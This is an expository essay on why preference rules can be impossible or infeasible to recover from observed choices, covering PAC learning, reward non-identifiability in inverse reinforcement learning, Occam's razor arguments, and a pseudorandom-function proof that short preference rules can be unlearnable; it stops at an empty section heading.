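# Computational hardness barriers to inferring preferences from observed behavior

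## What does it mean to recover a preference rule from behavior?

Inferring preferences from behavior means observing what a person chooses and working out the rule behind the choices. Economists do this to forecast how car buyers will respond to a tax, and engineers do it when they want software to follow its users' wishes but cannot write those wishes down. Both want to find a *preference rule*, which is a function or short program that returns which of two options a person prefers, or how good a single option is.

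Even if a person's choices contain enough information to single out the rule, finding it may take more computation than anyone could perform. The tools for making that idea precise come from computational learning theory, a branch of computer science that grew out of a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant, and from cryptography, which requires functions that nobody can work out from examples.

### Comparisons and demonstrations

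A *comparison* records that a person chose one option over another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of how developers tune chatbots to people's judgments, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbot answers. Someone asked who the South African president was. One chatbot answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so a current source is worth checking. The person preferred the longer answer.

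To turn this into a learning problem, we can write the question and the two answers as one string of bits, x, and attach a label that is 1 if the person chose the answer listed first and 0 otherwise. The preference rule is then an unknown function f, and each comparison supplies one labeled example, (x, f(x)). The observer's task has the same form as training a spam filter on messages that people have marked as spam or not spam.

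People sometimes contradict themselves, so real labels are noisy. The usual model of noisy comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each option a hidden score r and sets the probability that a person picks A over B to e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being picked. If A's score is 2 points higher, the chance is about 88%.

A *demonstration* records the actions someone took in a sequence of situations, such as a driver's turns on the way to work. Each step gives a labeled example (s, a), where the situation s is the input and the action a is the label. Fitting a predictor directly to these pairs is called imitation learning. It does not require assuming that the driver's turns are good ones, as Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

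*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) does make an assumption of that kind. It posits a *reward function* r(s, a), which scores each action in each situation, and in its standard form it supposes that the driver acts so as to make the expected value of

r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + …

as large as possible, where β is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The observer looks for a reward function under which the recorded actions come out as sensible. The procedure by which the driver turns rewards into actions, rational or not, is the driver's *planner*.

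Demonstrations fit the labeled-example model slightly less well than comparisons do, because the standard theory assumes that examples are independent, and the junction a driver reaches depends on the turns before it. An observer with records of many separate trips can avoid this problem by taking one random step from each.

### Three things an observer might want

The least demanding goal is to predict new choices. The observer wants a program that takes a new pair of options, from the same source as the old ones, and usually predicts correctly which option the person will pick. The program can be a very large neural network that looks nothing like the person's own rule.

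A more ambitious observer wants to state the rule itself, for example "she avoids hills unless the detour takes more than five minutes". People can read and dispute such a rule, but a method can predict behavior without producing one.

The third goal is a reward function good enough to act on in new situations. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest tax rates on new cars. The rate has hardly varied, so a pure predictor has no past data from which to learn the effect of a much lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated Danish car owners' preferences, then computed what people with those preferences would do under a range of other tax rates. On a larger scale, a project with Google Maps used 110 million trips to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters. Rawat and Rust report that the routes it recommended were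 16–24% better by the project's measure of quality.

An observer who has the rule in a form that a computer can run quickly can use it to predict the person's choices. The same is true of an observer who has the reward function and a fast way to compute the person's choices from it. So if nobody can efficiently predict a person's choices, nobody can efficiently recover a usable rule or a usable reward function either. But an observer may predict well without knowing what the person wants.

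### Three ways to fail

If the flat road was also the shorter one on every recorded trip, the driver may dislike hills or may dislike distance, and no number of further trips of the same kind will show which. Economists call this a failure of identification. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes identification as whether data can distinguish the true model from others that would produce the same observations. A rule is *identifiable* if an observer with unlimited data and computing power could determine it, up to stated equivalences. Reward functions are often not identifiable, because many different rewards can produce the same behavior.

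An observer may also simply have too few data. Three trips will not reveal much about anyone, even if three thousand would.

Even if the records are plentiful and the rule is identifiable, finding it may take too long. Learning theorists have separate terms for learning from a reasonable amount of data and learning in a reasonable time. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) calls a class of rules "statistically efficiently" learnable if a moderate number of examples suffices, and "computationally efficiently" learnable if an algorithm can also learn the rule in a moderate time.

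The remedies also differ, since ambiguity calls for a different kind of data, scarcity calls for more data, and a search that takes too long calls for a faster algorithm, which may not exist. Searching for a reward that fits demonstrations takes extra computation, because testing each candidate normally means working out how someone with that reward would behave. Rawat and Rust estimate that a single pass of the basic planning method takes about |A||S|² arithmetic operations, where |S| is the number of situations and |A| is the number of actions. If 20 features describe a situation and each can take 10 values, |S| is 10²⁰.

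### Probably approximately correct

Valiant's definition of successful learning, *PAC learning* (for "probably approximately correct"), concerns prediction. In *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025), the observer assumes that the unknown rule f belongs to some class of candidate rules. The observer sees m examples, drawn independently from an unknown source D and each given with its correct label f(x), and then outputs a predictor h. The error of h is the probability that h(x) differs from f(x) on a new example from D. The observer chooses in advance a tolerable error ε and a tolerable probability of failure δ, and succeeds if, for every rule in the class and every source D, the error of h is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

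Both tolerances are necessary. We cannot be certain of recovering an accurate rule, because the sample may be very unrepresentative. Some situations are also so rare that no reasonable sample would include them, so we cannot expect even an accurate rule to be right in every case.

An efficient learner must do all this in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the examples, of 1/ε and of 1/δ. The predictor must also run in polynomial time. Otherwise, a learner could simply output the raw data with an instruction to search for a rule that fits, leaving the search to be done when the predictor is used.

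A *proper* learner must output a rule of the assumed form, so if the class consists of short checklists, it must output a short checklist. An *improper* learner may output any efficient predictor, which is enough for prediction. Proper learning is closer to stating the rule, although even a proper learner's rule only has to be approximately right.

*Agnostic* learning, which is more realistic for human choices, drops the assumption that some rule in the class fits perfectly. Suppose the best checklist disagrees with 12% of a person's choices, because the person is inconsistent or because no checklist fully captures what they want. An agnostic learner must find a predictor with an error of at most 12% plus ε.

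PAC learning's guarantee covers only new examples from the same source as the old ones. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, considers this the model's most serious drawback and compares such a learner to a student who crams for an exam by solving last year's problems. If a PAC learner were trained on Danish car purchases, the guarantee would not extend to purchases made after the tax falls.

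### A rule 256 bits long

How many examples does a learner need? Call a candidate rule *consistent* if it reproduces every label in the sample, and let |H| be the number of candidates. Servedio gives the standard answer. If the learner finds any consistent candidate after seeing

m = (1/ε) (ln |H| + ln (1/δ))

examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ that candidate has error at most ε.

Suppose a person's preference rule is a program 256 bits long, about the length of 32 typed characters. There are 2²⁵⁶ strings of that length, so ln |H| is 256 × ln 2, or about 177.4. With an allowed error of 5% and a failure probability of 1%, for which ln (1/δ) is about 4.6, the formula gives 20 × (177.4 + 4.6), or about 3,640 comparisons, which a patient volunteer could supply in a few days.

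The bound holds because a bad candidate, one that errs on more than 5% of comparisons, is very unlikely to match every label. It matches one random label with probability below 0.95, and 3,640 independent labels with probability below 0.95³⁶⁴⁰, or about 10⁻⁸¹. There are about 10⁷⁷ candidates, so the chance that even one bad candidate matches all the labels is at most about 1 in 10,000, well within the 1% allowance. The formula gives slightly more labels than necessary because its derivation rounds conservatively. Every rule that fits all the labels is therefore almost certain to err on at most 5% of comparisons.

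But someone still has to find a rule that fits, and the obvious method is to try all 2²⁵⁶ candidates in turn. A machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10⁵¹ years, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. Lengthening the rule by one bit adds about 14 comparisons to the data requirement but doubles the search. Because brute-force search grows exponentially with the length of the rule, having enough data does not guarantee a feasible search.

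A preference rule can be easy to learn even when there are a huge number of candidates. Suppose a tenant compares each flat on offer with staying put, and moves exactly when the flat meets every condition on a private checklist. If 162 yes-or-no features describe a flat, and the checklist may require, forbid or ignore each one, there are 3¹⁶² possible checklists, slightly more than 2²⁵⁶. An observer can still find a good one quickly. The observer starts with all 324 possible conditions (a balcony, no balcony, a lift, no lift and so on) and, for each flat the tenant took, strikes out every condition the flat violates. This never removes one of the tenant's real conditions, so the remaining list rejects every flat the tenant rejected, and it accepts every flat the tenant took. With about 3,650 examples, this takes at most 1.2 million elementary checks, which a laptop can do in well under a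 second. The structure of checklists lets the observer avoid going through every candidate, and whether a preference rule is hard to learn depends on whether its class allows such a shortcut.

### What computer scientists mean by hard

Computer scientists call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time and inefficient if its running time grows exponentially. In Aaronson's example, multiplying two n-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes about n² steps, while the fastest known method of factoring an n-digit number into primes takes roughly 2 to the power n^(1/3). He grants that the distinction is crude, since an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps is useless and one that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be fine for most purposes. Such cases are rare enough in practice that the distinction has proved useful.

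The class P contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. The class NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, as with a completed sudoku. Finding a consistent preference rule is typically an NP problem, because an observer can quickly check a candidate rule against all the recorded comparisons. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971, as Maier (2026) records in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*. Servedio points out that if P and NP were equal, a polynomial-time search for consistent rules would exist for every reasonable class of rules, and the computational barrier to learning them would disappear. Every hardness result about learning such classes therefore rests on some unproved assumption.

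A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in NP. A *reduction* shows this by quickly translating any instance of a problem already known to be NP-hard into an instance of the new one. A classic reduction, which Servedio sketches, carries over directly to preferences. Suppose the tenant has three private checklists instead of one, and a flat is acceptable if it passes at least one of them. The known hard problem is three-coloring. Some points in a set are joined by lines, and the task is to paint each point red, blue or green so that no two joined points share a color.

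The translation gives each point its own feature of a flat. Each point also gets an accepted flat that lacks only that point's feature, and each line gets a rejected flat that lacks the two features at its ends. If a coloring exists, three checklists fit these records, where each checklist omits the features of one color (red, blue or green) and requires all the others. A flat that lacks only one red feature passes the checklist that omits red, while a flat that lacks two features of different colors fails all three. Conversely, any three checklists that fit the records give a coloring, because we can assign each checklist a color and paint each point the color of a checklist that its accepted flat passes.

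Suppose a proper PAC learner is given these records, with the permitted error set below one over the number of records. The learner must then get every record right, so it finds three fitting checklists whenever they exist, which solves the coloring problem. So no efficient proper learner exists for three-checklist tenants unless fast randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP.

Such a tenant's choices are still easy to predict. Three checklists joined by "or" are equivalent to one long checklist in which each item combines one condition from each list, such as "has a lift, or allows pets, or is on the ground floor". With 162 features there are at most 324³ such items, about 34 million, and the striking-out method works on them as before. The resulting predictor is accurate, but it may not translate back into three checklists. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013), in *From average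 case complexity to improper learning complexity*, explain why predicting choices can be easier than recovering the rule in general, not only in this example. The usual NP-hardness proof shows that it is hard to tell whether any rule in the class fits the sample. An improper learner doesn't have to answer that question, because it can use a rule outside the class that fits.

Barriers to prediction have therefore mostly come from cryptographic assumptions rather than NP-hardness. NP-hardness rules out a fast method that works on every instance, but nearly all instances could still be easy. Cryptographers need problems that are hard on typical instances, because a code that resists attack for only a few keys is worthless. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) observes that PAC learning combines worst-case and typical-case requirements, since the learner must cope with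 the worst rule in the class but needs accuracy only on typical examples.

The basic cryptographic assumption is that *one-way functions* exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. Multiplication is the standard candidate. It is easy to multiply two large random primes, but no known method recovers them from the product in a reasonable time.

Cryptographers can build a *pseudorandom function* (PRF) from any one-way function. A PRF is a family of functions, and a short secret key, say 256 bits, selects one of them. Anyone with the key can compute the selected function quickly on any input. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish the outputs from coin flips, even if the tester chooses the inputs. If a person's preferences followed such a function, about 3,640 comparisons would be enough to rule out nearly every wrong key, but an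 observer who could not find the right key would predict the next choice no better than by guessing.

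## What would behavior reveal to an observer with unlimited computing power?

Even with unlimited demonstrations and computing power, an observer could not be sure what a person wants. Ng and Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, pointed out that a reward function that scores every action zero makes all behavior equally good, so it fits whatever anyone does.

An observer can rule out the zero reward by requiring that the person's actions be strictly better than the alternatives, but a great many other rewards still fit the behavior. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the example of a person who moves from place A to place B, who may like B or may dislike A. Early methods chose the reward under which the observed behavior beats the next-best alternative by the widest margin, but nothing in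 the data favors that reward over the others that fit.

### Potential shaping

In 1999 Ng and colleagues had already described a general way of producing such rival rewards. Give every situation s an arbitrary number φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for taking action a in s and arriving in s′ to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + β φ(s′) − φ(s).

Behavior that was best under r is still best under r′, because the additions cancel along any path. The person gains βφ(s′) on arriving in s′, then loses φ(s′) at the next step, where rewards count β times as much. Over an endless path only −φ(s₀) remains, and the person's actions can't change it because it depends only on where they started.

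Suppose a person is either at home or in the park, and each hour stays or walks to the other place. Let β be 0.9. Here are three reward functions for this person.

| Situation and action | Likes the park | Dislikes home | Likes the walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home, stay | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| At home, walk to the park | −1 | −2 | 8 |
| In the park, stay | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| In the park, walk home | −1 | −2 | −11 |

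If the person likes the park, staying there forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. Walking there from home is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and waiting an hour first is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the person sets out at once. Setting φ to 10 in both places gives "dislikes home", and setting it to 10 in the park and 0 at home gives "likes the walk". Under all three sets of preferences, setting out is worth 0.8 more than waiting, and once in the park, staying is worth 3.8 more than leaving. Because the person would act the same way under each set, no record of their movements can show which one they have.

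Liking the park and liking the walk can lead to different behavior when the environment changes. Suppose a keeper starts sending visitors home after an hour. Someone who likes the park would now lose 1 on the walk and gain 0.9 from an hour in the park, so they stay at home. Someone who likes the walk gains 8 on every trip and keeps going back. More generally, Rawat and Rust point out that rewards that imply the same behavior in one environment can imply different behavior in another. The observer has learned a score for each action in each situation, and that score includes the consequences the action had before the change.

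The ambiguity does little harm as long as the environment and the discounting stay the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, under this condition, any reward function that fits the choices correctly gives how much better one way of behaving is than another. An observer who only wants to advise this person about the park as it is now can therefore use any of the three columns.

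Potential shaping is not the only source of ambiguity for a perfect planner, because perfect choices reveal which action is best but little about how much better it is. Noisy choices reveal more about that difference. The standard noisy model gives each action a value Q(s, a), its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and assumes that the person picks each action with probability proportional to e^Q. If someone at home sets out 59% of the time and otherwise stays, the value of setting out exceeds the value of staying by ln(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36.

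Under this model, two reward functions produce the same choice probabilities if and only if they differ by potential shaping (Kang, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, 2026). Kang credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extended it from finite sets of situations and actions to continuous ones, where the observer must also allow for arbitrary rewards in situations that never arise. In the park example, the reward function has four unknown numbers, but the choices provide only two, one probability for each place. This leaves φ(home) and φ(park) undetermined.

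### What restores identification

Economists usually fill the gap by assuming they know the reward of one action, called the *anchor action*, in every situation. In a classic study of when a bus company replaces its engines, the anchor is replacement, because the analyst knows what a new engine costs. The observer first uses the choice frequencies to find the difference in value between each action and the anchor. The observer then combines the anchor's known reward with how often the person picks it to get an equation for the value of each situation. This equation has exactly one solution because β is below 1, and all the other rewards follow by subtraction.

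This works because a shaping that leaves the anchor's reward unchanged must satisfy φ(s) = β φ(s′), averaged over the situations s′ that the anchor leads to. The largest absolute value of φ is then at most β times itself, so φ is zero everywhere.

Kang calls the anchor a normalization and not a restriction, since it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the same assumption far from innocuous. Kang is right about fitting past behavior, and Rawat and Rust are right about predicting behavior in new situations. Suppose our observer assumes that doing nothing is worth nothing, and so sets the reward for staying put to zero in both places. If the person actually likes the park, the observer recovers exactly the "likes the walk" column, which fits past behavior perfectly. But the observer then wrongly predicts that the person will keep walking to the park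 even when they keep being sent home.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* extends the method from a single anchor action to any known weighted average of the rewards in each situation. In medicine, for instance, historical outcomes could show how well patients in a given condition did on average under the usual mix of treatments, and that average can serve as the anchor. This assumption seems better because it rests on a measurement rather than a guess about which action counts as doing nothing.

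The alternative is to watch the same person in a second environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch worked out when this is enough. Let P_a be the table of probabilities with which action a leads from each situation to each other one, and let P̃_a and β̃ be the corresponding table and discount in the second environment. A change to the rewards goes unnoticed in both places only if there are potentials φ and φ̃ with

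(I − βP_a) φ = (I − β̃P̃_a) φ̃ for every action a,

where I is the identity matrix. Stacking these equations for all the actions gives a matrix with 2|S| columns, where |S| is the number of situations. Constant potentials always solve the equations, so the rank of the matrix, which counts its independent columns, is at most 2|S| − 1. If the rank reaches that figure, constants are the only solutions, and the observer knows the reward function up to an added constant.

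The park with the keeper meets this condition. Three of the four actions have the same consequences in both environments, and together they force the two sets of potentials to be equal. Staying in the park then changes the reward by 0.9φ(park) − φ(park) under the old rules and by 0.9φ(home) − φ(park) under the new ones. These two changes are equal only if φ(home) = φ(park). So an observer who has seen the person both before and after the keeper's arrival can rule out "likes the walk". The observer still cannot tell "likes the park" from "dislikes home", but those two rewards differ by one point an hour whatever the person does, which never affects a choice. The method also works here if the park's rules stay the same and the person's discount factor falls from 0.9 to, for example, 0.5.

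Some machine learning methods try to avoid both routes by restricting the form of the reward. Adversarial IRL trains a network to tell real demonstrations from imitations, and splits the network's score into a reward part and a potential part. Kang finds that this split recovers the true reward only if the reward does not depend on the action, actions have no random effects, the situations are well enough connected and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact optimum. If any condition fails, the shaping ambiguity returns. A model in which a person dislikes the walk itself violates the first condition.

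### What comparisons leave open

Asking the person to compare options avoids some of this trouble. An observer can ask whether they would rather spend an hour in the park or an hour walking there. If the person judges only the hour itself, and not where they end up afterward, the answer shows whether they like the park or the walk, which even endless demonstrations could not show.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, unlimited comparisons determine r(A) − r(B) for every pair the person has compared, because this difference is the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the differences unchanged. The constant does not matter within one set of options, but in chatbot data people normally compare answers to the same question, so a different constant can be added to the scores for each question. The data therefore do not determine whether the best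 answer to one question pleased the person more than the best answer to another.

The size of a point is also a convention. An 88% preference could mean a gap of 2 points with ordinary noise, or a gap of 4 points with twice as much noise. This doesn't matter if the noise is the same everywhere. But if a person chooses wine carelessly and medicines carefully, the fitted scores will exaggerate how much they care about medicines compared with wine. If a person never contradicts themselves, their choices reveal only a ranking, because widening the gaps always improves the model's fit.

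### When the planner is unknown too

All of this takes the planner as given, by assuming that the person looks ahead correctly and errs only at random. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens when the observer must also infer the planner.

The setup favors the observer by assuming they already know exactly what the person would do in every situation. Let π be this complete pattern of behavior, and let p(R) be the behavior that a planner p produces from a reward function R. The observer must find a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π.

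Every reward function R is compatible with the observed policy π, because a planner that ignores its input and always outputs π reproduces the behavior when paired with R. An observer who has to act for the person on this basis can go badly wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that for every course of action, there is some reward function under which the loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

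An impossibility result of this kind is not surprising by itself, since it allows absurd planners. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, which prefers simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and they show that the remedy fails. For the person who walks to the park and stays there, three absurd explanations are

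- a planner that always produces this behavior, paired with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that grabs the smallest immediate reward, paired with a reward of −1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else.

Adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns the shortest program for any pair that fits, sensible or not, into a program for π. A few more lines turn that into a program for any of the absurd pairs, since each is just π with some trivial wrapping. So the shortest program for an absurd pair is longer than the one for the simplest explanation by at most a small constant. The size of the constant depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair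 has a one-letter name. The argument holds in any language where the wrapping operations are short.

The same reasoning applies to reversing someone's wishes. Let −p be the planner that, given a reward function, does what p would do with its negative. Then −p paired with −R produces the same behavior as p paired with R, and the description grows only by a couple of minus signs. In our example, this is a person who dislikes the park and always acts against their own wishes. An observer cannot distinguish this person from the sensible one by favoring simpler descriptions. Observing a second environment doesn't help either, because the two behave identically in every environment.

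Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the sensible pair is much longer than the absurd ones. Splitting behavior into wishes and mistakes requires stating how large each mistake is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and seemed to do so more for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to include how much of each price was bias. People's judgments about such questions differ across cultures and change with the wording, which suggests that the split contains information that the behavior does not. The claim about length is a conjecture, and I see no easy way to prove it, since a proof would need a definition of "sensible".

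Even without the conjecture, a reward function and its negative are tied for simplicity, so an observer who relies on simplicity alone can't choose between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider several repairs. Counting running time as well as length does not help, because the planner that always produces π runs as fast as π does. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward does not help either, because each absurd pair has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex excludes the three pairs above but admits mixtures that use one absurd explanation in some situations and another in the rest.

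### Assuming that people are roughly rational

People infer each other's wishes all the time, and they often agree about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which do not come from observation. The natural reply to their theorem is to give the observer the same assumptions.

An observer could make the mild assumption that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random. This rules out the perverse planner, which does worse than chance, and the zero reward, under which nobody can do better than chance. But it still allows the grabbing planner paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, because under that reward the person always succeeds. The assumption therefore determines little beyond the sign of the reward.

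The noisy model of choice is a much stronger assumption, and with a known discount, all the theorems about shaping and anchors hold again. But the model is hard to check. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that it can fit any behavior in which every action has some chance of occurring. Records from a single environment can therefore never refute it, however irrational the person is. Two environments allow a test. In the park example, they supply four choice probabilities, but only three numbers in the reward function matter, so the model could fail to fit. A failure would show that the person is not a noisy planner of the assumed kind, but not which mistake they make.

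An observer could also make an assumption between these two. Armstrong and Mindermann call it promising to start with a noisily rational planner and adjust it to fit a person with systematic biases. They also consider using information about how the person reaches decisions. In their example, Alice holds a full house at poker, and only four tens would beat her. Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and be going by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be going by his confidence. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. If Alice were a program, its code might show whether it goes by the odds or by Bob's confidence. But a brain has no labeled variables, and even with a program the observer would have to trust that a variable labeled as an estimate of the cards really is one.

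The reply is therefore right that, with assumptions, an observer can choose between explanations that fit the behavior equally well. But the choice depends on those assumptions, which the observer can only partly check against the data.

### What a wrong planner does to the inferred reward

Suppose the person likes the park, chooses by the noisy rule and discounts at 0.9. They will set out from home about 59% of the time. An observer who assumes that the person never thinks ahead has to explain this by the pleasure of the walk, and infers that walking is about 0.35 points better than staying at home, when it is actually 1 point worse. More data will make the observer more confident in the wrong sign.

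Steinhardt and Evans raised this worry in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), with the example of someone who studies every night to do well on a test. An observer who misses the long-term plan will conclude that the person enjoys studying. Systematic weaknesses cause the opposite error. Noise averages out over many records, but if a person gives in to the same temptation every evening, an observer whose model allows only for noise will conclude that the person wants to give in.

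Some errors in the observer's model of the person are harmless. If the observer misjudges how noisy the person is, and the noise is the same everywhere, the inferred rewards are all too large or too small by the same factor, but their order is right. Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), worked out which differences between the real and the assumed planner are harmless in this way. For the standard models, a wrong noise level is harmless, but a wrong discount rate or a wrong model of the effects of actions is not. In a 2024 sequel, they concluded that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. This weakens the strong version of the reply to Armstrong and Mindermann, because nobody knows exactly how a real person discounts future rewards.

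### One reward function for many people

Developers often pool comparisons from many people and fit a single set of scores, as if one person had made all the choices. This model of the chooser is also wrong. If the pool splits evenly between A and B, everyone may be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer A and half B. An observer cannot distinguish these cases from anonymous pooled records, but could from repeated choices known to come from the same people.

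The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model predicts as many wins for each option as the option actually had. If every pair comes up equally often, the fitted scores therefore rank the options by their total wins. Election theorists call this ranking the Borda count.

The fitted model's ranking can go against a majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of its comparisons against A and all of them against C, or 70% overall, so B gets the highest score. The model predicts that about 58% of people would choose B over A, but only 40% do. Without C, A would have scored highest. The scores result from applying a voting rule to a particular list of options, and they may not match the preferences of anyone in the pool.

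### Ambiguity without hardness, and hardness without ambiguity

None of these limits has to do with computing time. In a small environment like the park, finding a reward function that fits is trivial. The observer counts how often the person takes each action in each situation and uses the logarithm of that frequency as the reward. Rawat and Rust point out that this reward always fits perfectly but generally differs from the true one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that one common way of fitting rewards is a convex problem, so a search can't get stuck in a false minimum, though many reward functions may share the true minimum. Shehab and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for rewards that change over time. It assumes that wishes rarely change, and so chooses a reward function with the fewest changes from among those that fit.

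By contrast, an observer with unlimited computing power would identify the pseudorandom preferences described earlier by trying every key. The behavior leaves no ambiguity about them, and an ordinary observer fails only because the search takes too much computation.

A person can present both problems or neither, and solving one does not solve the other. An observer with more computing power still could not tell whether someone likes the park or is perverse about avoiding it, and an anchor action does not shorten the search for a key. The problems also arise at different stages. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer starts with a perfect prediction of everything the person will do, while the computational question is whether anyone could obtain such a prediction.

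## Can a short preference rule be infeasible to learn from behavior?

Yes, a short preference rule can be infeasible to learn if one-way functions exist. For some such rules, no efficient observer can predict choices between new options noticeably better than chance, even with enough records of past choices to determine the rule.

The proof builds such a preference from a pseudorandom function (PRF). It then shows that any efficient method for predicting the person's choices could also distinguish the function's outputs from coin flips, which by definition no efficient test can do. Servedio notes that Valiant pointed out this consequence for learning in the 1984 paper that introduced PAC learning, just after cryptographers had learned to construct such functions.

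### Growing a huge function from a short key

In 1950 Alan Turing questioned whether enough observation of a machine that follows fixed rules would reveal those rules. He had put a small program on a computer in Manchester that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to an untried number. The survey *Pseudorandom Functions* (Bogdanov and Rosen) opens with this challenge. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1983) formally defined functions that are unpredictable in this way and showed how to construct them. It compares such a function to an enormous pad that lists the outcomes of independent coin flips and that the user can open at any page.

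The construction starts from a *pseudorandom generator* G, a program that stretches n random bits into 2n bits that no efficient test can distinguish from 2n coin flips. Later work showed how to build such a generator from any one-way function. G₀(s) denotes the first half of G's output on the string s, and G₁(s) denotes the second half.

Suppose three yes-or-no features describe a flat, and one flat has no balcony, a lift and no parking space, which we write as 010. The program runs G on the key k and keeps the first half, because the first feature is 0. It runs G on that half and keeps the second half of the result, because the second feature is 1. Then it runs G once more and keeps the first half:

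F_k(010) = G₀(G₁(G₀(k))).

With 128 features, the program runs G 128 times to evaluate a flat. The possible flats are the 2¹²⁸ tips of a branching tree, far too many to write down, but each evaluation follows only one path.

The outputs look random because no efficient test can distinguish the two halves of G(k) from two independent random strings. We can therefore replace the halves with truly random strings, which then serve as fresh random inputs to G on the next level. We make the same swap there, and so on down to the tips. A tester who looks at q flats touches at most q points on each of the n levels, so the argument needs at most qn swaps. If each swap changes the tester's chance of accepting by at most τ, all of them together change it by at most qnτ.

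The definition of a PRF makes "looks random" exact. Let R be a truly random function, a table that contains fresh coin flips for every possible input. The functions F_k are pseudorandom if every efficient test T satisfies

|Pr[T accepts F_k] − Pr[T accepts R]| ≤ a negligible amount,

where k is a random key that the test never sees. The test may choose each input in the light of the earlier answers.

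### A predictor would give the function away

Now suppose a person chooses between options that each have n yes-or-no features. Their utility for option x is F_k(x), read as a whole number, and they choose whichever of two options has the higher utility. This person satisfies the usual axioms of rational choice, because they can rank any two options and their ranking never runs in a circle.

Suppose a learning program takes m comparisons between random options and outputs a predictor that is right about a new random pair with probability 1/2 + γ. We can turn this program into a test for pseudorandomness. Imagine a sealed box that returns a number for any option we submit. It contains either F_k, for a random key we do not know, or a truly random function R. To find out which, we

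1. draw m random pairs of options, get the box's number for every option, and record which option in each pair has the higher number;
2. run the learning program on these records to obtain a predictor;
3. draw one new random pair, and compare the prediction with the box's numbers;
4. answer "F_k" if the prediction was right, and "R" if it was wrong.

If the box contains F_k, the records are exactly what the learning program would see if it observed our person, so we answer "F_k" with probability 1/2 + γ. If the box contains R, the numbers for two options that have not come up before depend on fresh coin flips, which have nothing to do with the records. Any prediction is then right half the time. The exceptions are that one of the new options may have appeared earlier, which has probability at most 4m/2ⁿ, and that the two numbers may tie, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. So the two probabilities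 of answering "F_k" differ by at least

γ − (4m + 1)/2ⁿ.

With 128 features and a million comparisons, the correction is about 10⁻³². Our test takes little longer than the learning program, so it is efficient if the program is. Since no efficient test can show more than a negligible difference, γ must be negligible. Bogdanov and Rosen give the same argument for functions with yes-or-no outputs.

This shows that the learning program fails for nearly every key, which is a stronger result than ruling out PAC learning, since PAC learning requires success for every rule in the class. A program may still succeed for a few keys, for instance by always trying the same thousand keys first. But if it reached 51% accuracy for one key in a thousand, we could check its predictor on 400,000 new pairs, where 51% is more than twelve standard deviations above guessing. We would then detect F_k one time in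 a thousand and almost never mistake R for it, which is a larger difference than a PRF allows.

The argument depends on the options being new. An option that has already beaten nine others is the best of ten, so it will beat an eleventh with probability 10/11 whatever the key, and an observer can predict this without knowing the rule. If a restaurant serves the same 12 dishes every night, 66 comparisons cover every pair and leave nothing to predict. The difficulty arises only when the possible options vastly outnumber the ones the observer has seen, as with flats, essays or chatbot answers.

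### The same argument for demonstrations

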